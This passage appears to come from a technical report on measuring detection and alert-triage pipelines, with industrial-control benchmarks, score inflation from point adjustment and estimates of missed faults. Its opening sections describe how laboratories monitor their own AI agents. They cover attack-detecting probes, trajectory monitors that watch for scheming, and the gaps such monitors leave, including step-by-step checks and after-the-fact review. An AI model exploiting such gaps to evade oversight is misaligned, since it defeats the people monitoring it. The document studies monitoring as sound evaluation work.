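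Testing the probe and classifier together supports the earlier argument for using different kinds of evidence. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and a classifier. The probe and one classifier also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together, even though running two classifiers uses more compute. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same data, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

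### What laboratories publish about monitoring their own agents

Laboratories also monitor the agents their employees use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures and began monitoring whole trajectories, the sequences of steps an agent takes. A monitor that examines one step at a time could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together do damage.

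According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier monitor of the company's coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. Safety and security staff reviewed these conversations, which averaged six or seven a day, few enough to investigate properly.

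These figures cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because they do not include how many alerts concerned real misbehaviour. They cannot be used to calculate recall either. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that nothing serious happened or that the monitor missed something serious.

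The developers' published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic's paper gives a refusal rate on real traffic, Google DeepMind's gives false alarms and misses on test sets, and the report on OpenAI's monitor gives numbers of alerts. None of them gives recall on real traffic, which would require finding the harmful cases the monitor missed.

Monitoring on this scale also takes computing power away from other work. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

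Speed is another limit. The monitor of OpenAI's coding agents checks actions after they happen, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster checks could eventually run beforehand. Until then, an alert can help someone restore a deleted file but comes too late to keep a leaked password secret.

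## Measuring a whole pipeline

An end-to-end test measures a whole pipeline by sending known faults and ordinary data through every stage and counting what reaches the operator. An engineer cannot predict the pipeline's performance by multiplying the published results of its stages, because each stage changes the mix of cases that the next one receives. A stage can therefore do well in its own test and badly in the pipeline.

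### Why the results of single stages do not add up

In one of Canale's simulations, using better earlier stages with the same language model nearly doubled the share of attacks that stayed visible after the model's check, an effect that no test of the model alone could have predicted.

Tests of single stages also tend to contain far too high a share of real faults. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts on 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent missed 14 of the attacks and let through 85 of the false alarms, so its precision was 84 percent. At the same pass rates, the 100 false candidates and 0.95 real faults a day in the worked example would leave 27 false alarms a day and a precision of about 3 percent.

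The operator's mistakes also affect the performance of the whole pipeline. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its model, the automatic stages detect 98.4 percent of attacks, and the analyst recognises 90 percent of the real attacks among the alerts they review. Alerts that the analyst has no time to review still lead to action. When the analyst can review only 12 percent of alerts, the whole system responds to 97.1 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 12.6 percent. When the analyst reviews every alert, these figures fall to 88.5 and 0.7 percent. The detector's recall therefore overstates the share of attacks that the whole system responds to.

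### What to fix before the test

Engineers should choose thresholds on one dataset and test them on another, preferably from a later period. Canale fixed thresholds on three simulations and tested them on seven more. The best pipelines found almost the same share of attacks as they did with thresholds fitted to the test data. They averaged 8.7 to 11 false alarms a day against a budget of ten, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven simulations. A plant with a strict budget therefore needs to set its thresholds for fewer false alarms than the budget allows.

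Evaluators also have to fix the alarm budget in advance, because it can change which method ranks higher. In the same study, simple signature rules found 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A pipeline that combined signals found 63 percent and raised 11. When the alarm budget was 100 a day, the signature rules found 1 percent of attacks.

Engineers should keep some types of fault out of all training and tuning, as Canale did with ten types of attack. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99 percent for industrial detectors that learn from examples of attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined these detectors and found that the rate fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 percent for some types of attack missing from their training data. A detector trained only on normal data can have a milder version of this problem if engineers use known faults to choose its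 settings.

The last choice is whether to count readings, alarms or faults. Canale's tuned rules found 52 percent of attacks within ten false alarms a day, and a program that combined related signals found 63 percent. But when analysts could open only ten case files a day, each containing all the alerts about one person or device, the rules found 25 percent and the program found 21 percent. These figures are low partly because the simulated company had about 35 attacks a day. An engineer should count in the unit that takes up the operator's time, and measure recall in faults.

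### How point adjustment inflates a score

Many published scores rely on a convention called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during a fault, the scoring program counts every reading in that fault as flagged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that an operator who receives one alarm can examine the surrounding data and identify the whole fault.

Suppose that a test contains 10,000 readings, of which 1,000 belong to one long fault. The F1 score is

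F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of fault readings flagged, FP the number of normal readings flagged and FN the number of fault readings missed. The next table compares a fairly good detector with one that flags 1 percent of readings at random.

| Detector | Fault readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 700 of 1,000 | 200 of 9,000 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
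| Random | 10 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The random detector is almost certain to flag at least one of the 1,000 fault readings. Point adjustment then counts all 1,000 as correct flags instead of 10, while the number of false flags stays at 90, so precision rises from 10 to 92 percent. An operator would still receive up to 90 false alarms for one fault.

The inflation depends on how long faults last. The random detector would catch a fault lasting ten readings only about 10 percent of the time.

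### Which SWaT results this affects

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared seven published detectors with three that had learned nothing. One gave every reading a random score, one used the size of the normalised readings as the score, and one was an untrained neural network. These are the results on SWaT.

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 |
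|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 0.853 | 0.550 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.805 | 0.775 |
| MSCRED | 0.868 | 0.662 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 |
| Random score | 0.969 | 0.216 |

With point adjustment, the random score beat all seven published detectors. Without it, the random score did about as well as flagging every reading, which would score 0.22 because 12 percent of the test readings are abnormal. A point-adjusted score of 0.9 on SWaT is therefore no evidence that a detector works better than chance.

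Only GDN clearly beat the untrained network on ordinary F1. The untrained network predicts values near zero, so its error is roughly the size of the readings, which are extreme during many of the faults. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that simple methods often matched or beat complex networks on common test data. Kim and colleagues chose all the thresholds to maximize the score on the test data, so even the ordinary F1 scores are higher than a plant could expect.

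Ordinary F1 also gives long attacks more weight on SWaT because it counts individual readings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes one attack on a pump that disrupted the whole system and was relatively easy to detect. Any model that detects this attack gets a much higher F1 score, even if it misses many others.

The WaXAI and GiBy results on SWaT count attacks, so neither problem affects them directly, though they remain hard to interpret without false-alarm rates.

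### Flawed test data

A better score does not help if the test data are too easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, solved 316 of the 367 series in a popular collection from Yahoo with a single line of code each. Success on these series is therefore weak evidence that a complex detector works well. The result does not show that one line of code makes a good detector, because Wu and Keogh used the known answers to search for the best settings for each series.

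They also found mislabelled faults, and series in which more than half of the test data were abnormal. In about half of the NASA recordings, the faulty values differed from normal ones by many orders of magnitude. The NASA team used these recordings to test its pruning filter, so the filter may do less well on subtler faults.

Wu and Keogh give an example of a weakening pump that causes a fault every midnight for ten days. A detector that finds only the first fault has the same 10 percent recall as one that finds only the last, but it could save ten batches of product instead of one. They recommend test series with exactly one fault, which the detector only has to locate. This makes scoring simple but leaves out false alarms, which they say researchers should test separately.

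### What newer benchmarks do instead

Several papers from 2026 use TSB-AD, a benchmark that separates tuning from testing. According to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), it has 68 series for choosing settings and 530 for the final comparison. Its nine measures include point-adjusted F1, but the main one is VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and over several margins of error around the start and end of each fault.

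*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could do well on the measures that have replaced point adjustment. The next table shows how often a random detector reached at least 90 percent of the best score among six real detectors, on 250 series. The right-hand column shows the results when only the best of 41 random attempts is counted. VUS-ROC is similar to VUS-PR but uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision, and affiliation F1 gives credit for flags close in time to a fault.

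| Measure | One attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |

VUS-PR remains reliable because the precision of random flags stays close to the share of abnormal readings, typically 0.34 percent here. The other two measures are risky if researchers try many versions of a detector and publish the best.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for luck by subtracting the score that a random detector would get:

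adjusted score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

For example, a random detector typically gets an affiliation F1 of 0.68. A detector that scores 0.80 therefore has an adjusted score of only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

A plant cannot tell from any of these measures how many false alarms to expect. VUS-PR covers every possible threshold rather than the one a plant uses. *ExCal* (2026) warns against reading its F1 scores as performance at a threshold chosen for use. A pipeline also discards some candidates, so it may not produce the continuous score that VUS-PR requires. Recall and the number of false alarms per day, measured at fixed thresholds, are more useful to a control room.

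### Estimating what the filters discard

The verifier in the worked example discards about 90 false candidates and 0.095 real faults a day. About 99.9 percent of its discards are therefore correct, even though it discards a tenth of the detected faults. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports how often dismissals are correct, along with the share of attacks dismissed and the share of alerts sent to analysts.

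To estimate the losses, an engineer can examine a random sample of discarded candidates and scale up the result. Suppose a filter discards 9,000 candidates over 100 days and passes 180 real ones. The engineer examines 300 of the discards and finds three real ones, or 1 percent. That suggests the filter discarded about 90 real ones in total and kept 180 of 270, or 67 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1 percent runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so the filter may have kept between 41 and 91 percent of the real ones.

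Finding no real candidates in the sample is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share p of the discarded candidates are real, the probability of finding none in 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 percent, this is 0.049, so at 95 percent confidence, the true share could still be about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

In 100 days, the verifier in the worked example passes about 86 real faults and discards about 9,000 candidates. If 1 percent of the discarded candidates were real faults, the verifier would have lost 90, more than it passed. Finding no real faults in a sample of 300 discarded candidates therefore cannot rule out that the verifier loses half of all real faults. Lowering the upper limit on the share of real faults among the discards from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take a sample of about 3,000, again with no real faults. At the Illinois computing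 centre, only 0.01 percent of alerts came from successful attacks, so even a limit of 0.1 percent would be ten times too high to be informative.

Engineers can learn more from a sample by including more of the candidates that the filter only just discarded, provided they correct for this oversampling when they extrapolate from the sample. They should also mix in some candidates that the filter passed, so that the reviewer does not know which ones it discarded.

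Sampling works only if the system keeps its discarded candidates. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams suppress false positives, distinguishes sorting the alerts that a rule produces from permanently narrowing the rule. A narrowed rule no longer flags the excluded events, so engineers can sample those events only if they keep the old version running in the background.

Randomly sampling unflagged windows cannot reveal the faults that the detector missed, because faults are so rare among those windows. Independent records, such as the Illinois centre's record of successful attacks, can help.

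### Planting test faults

Engineers can also plant faults. They might add a slow drift to a recorded level reading, or close a valve on a spare tank. Because they know when each fault starts, they can see which stage, including the detector, missed it.

In Canale's simulations, every pipeline that kept to an alarm budget missed planted attacks that appeared in only one log, such as copying a whole database table. Canale then added a check on how much data each account normally reads at each hour of the day. With this check, the recommended pipeline found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false alarms, although the check was written with these attacks in mind.

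Planted faults can also show when a change has damaged the pipeline. Canale suggests running fresh simulated attacks every night and comparing the results with reference values. In one trial, all the main measures stayed within three standard deviations of those values, so a larger deviation could serve as a warning.

A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the pipeline catches 18 out of 20, its true recall for faults of that kind could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Even if it catches 60 out of 60, recall could be as low as 95 percent. The results cover only faults that somebody thought of, so the person who plants them should not be the one who tuned the pipeline. Precision has to be measured during ordinary operation, because planting 20 faults a day would make the alarms look far more reliable than they are.

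### Running silently, then with operators

Before a pipeline controls what operators see, engineers can run it silently on live data and record what it would have done while operators keep using the existing alarms. Elastic, a software company, describes a similar approach for its alert-checking product. The product does not close alerts automatically by default, and Elastic suggests starting with notes and comparing them with analysts' decisions. Analysts should decide before they see the notes, because the notes may otherwise influence their decisions and bias the comparison.

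A silent run can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both systems miss. Suppose both detect 25 faults, the new pipeline alone detects 5, and the existing alarms alone detect 10. If the two systems miss faults independently, both missed about 5 × 10 / 25 = 2 faults. Shared weaknesses would make the true number higher. Someone also has to investigate the new pipeline's alarms to find out which are real.

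Researchers have to compare people working with and without a stage to learn how it affects operators. *SIR-Bench* compares its agent's detection rate of 97 percent with a range of 85 to 90 percent for human analysts. But that range comes from general operational data rather than from analysts working on the same cases, so the comparison does not show that the agent was better.

A fairer design would randomly assign whole shifts to work with or without the new stage. Assigning individual alarms would be less informative, because false alarms affect how operators treat the next alarm. Researchers would count the faults that operators handled, the unnecessary interventions and the time taken. They would need about 200 faults in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent in the share of faults handled. At one fault a day, collecting them would take more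 than a year, so most of the faults would probably have to be planted.

Speed alone would be a misleading measure. In Canale's simulation, a system that acted automatically on the language model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes. Having a person review every alert increased that time to 28.7 minutes but contained 32 attacks. The automatic system needed 6 reviews a day instead of 76, but two of its 16 daily actions disrupted harmless activity.

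### A result from a working security centre

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that, over six months in a real security operations centre, its system reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61 percent, with a false-negative rate of 1.36 percent over millions of alerts. If the system removed 61 percent of the false candidates in the worked example and 1.36 percent of the detected faults, it would be worthwhile as long as a missed fault did no more harm than about 4,700 false alarms, compared with a limit of 947 for the example's own verifier.

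This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the false-negative rate depends on how well the centre knew which alerts were real. If it relied on analysts' verdicts, an attack that the analysts also dismissed would not count as a miss. The rate also excludes attacks that never raised an alert. Planting attacks during the same six months would have tested for both kinds of miss.
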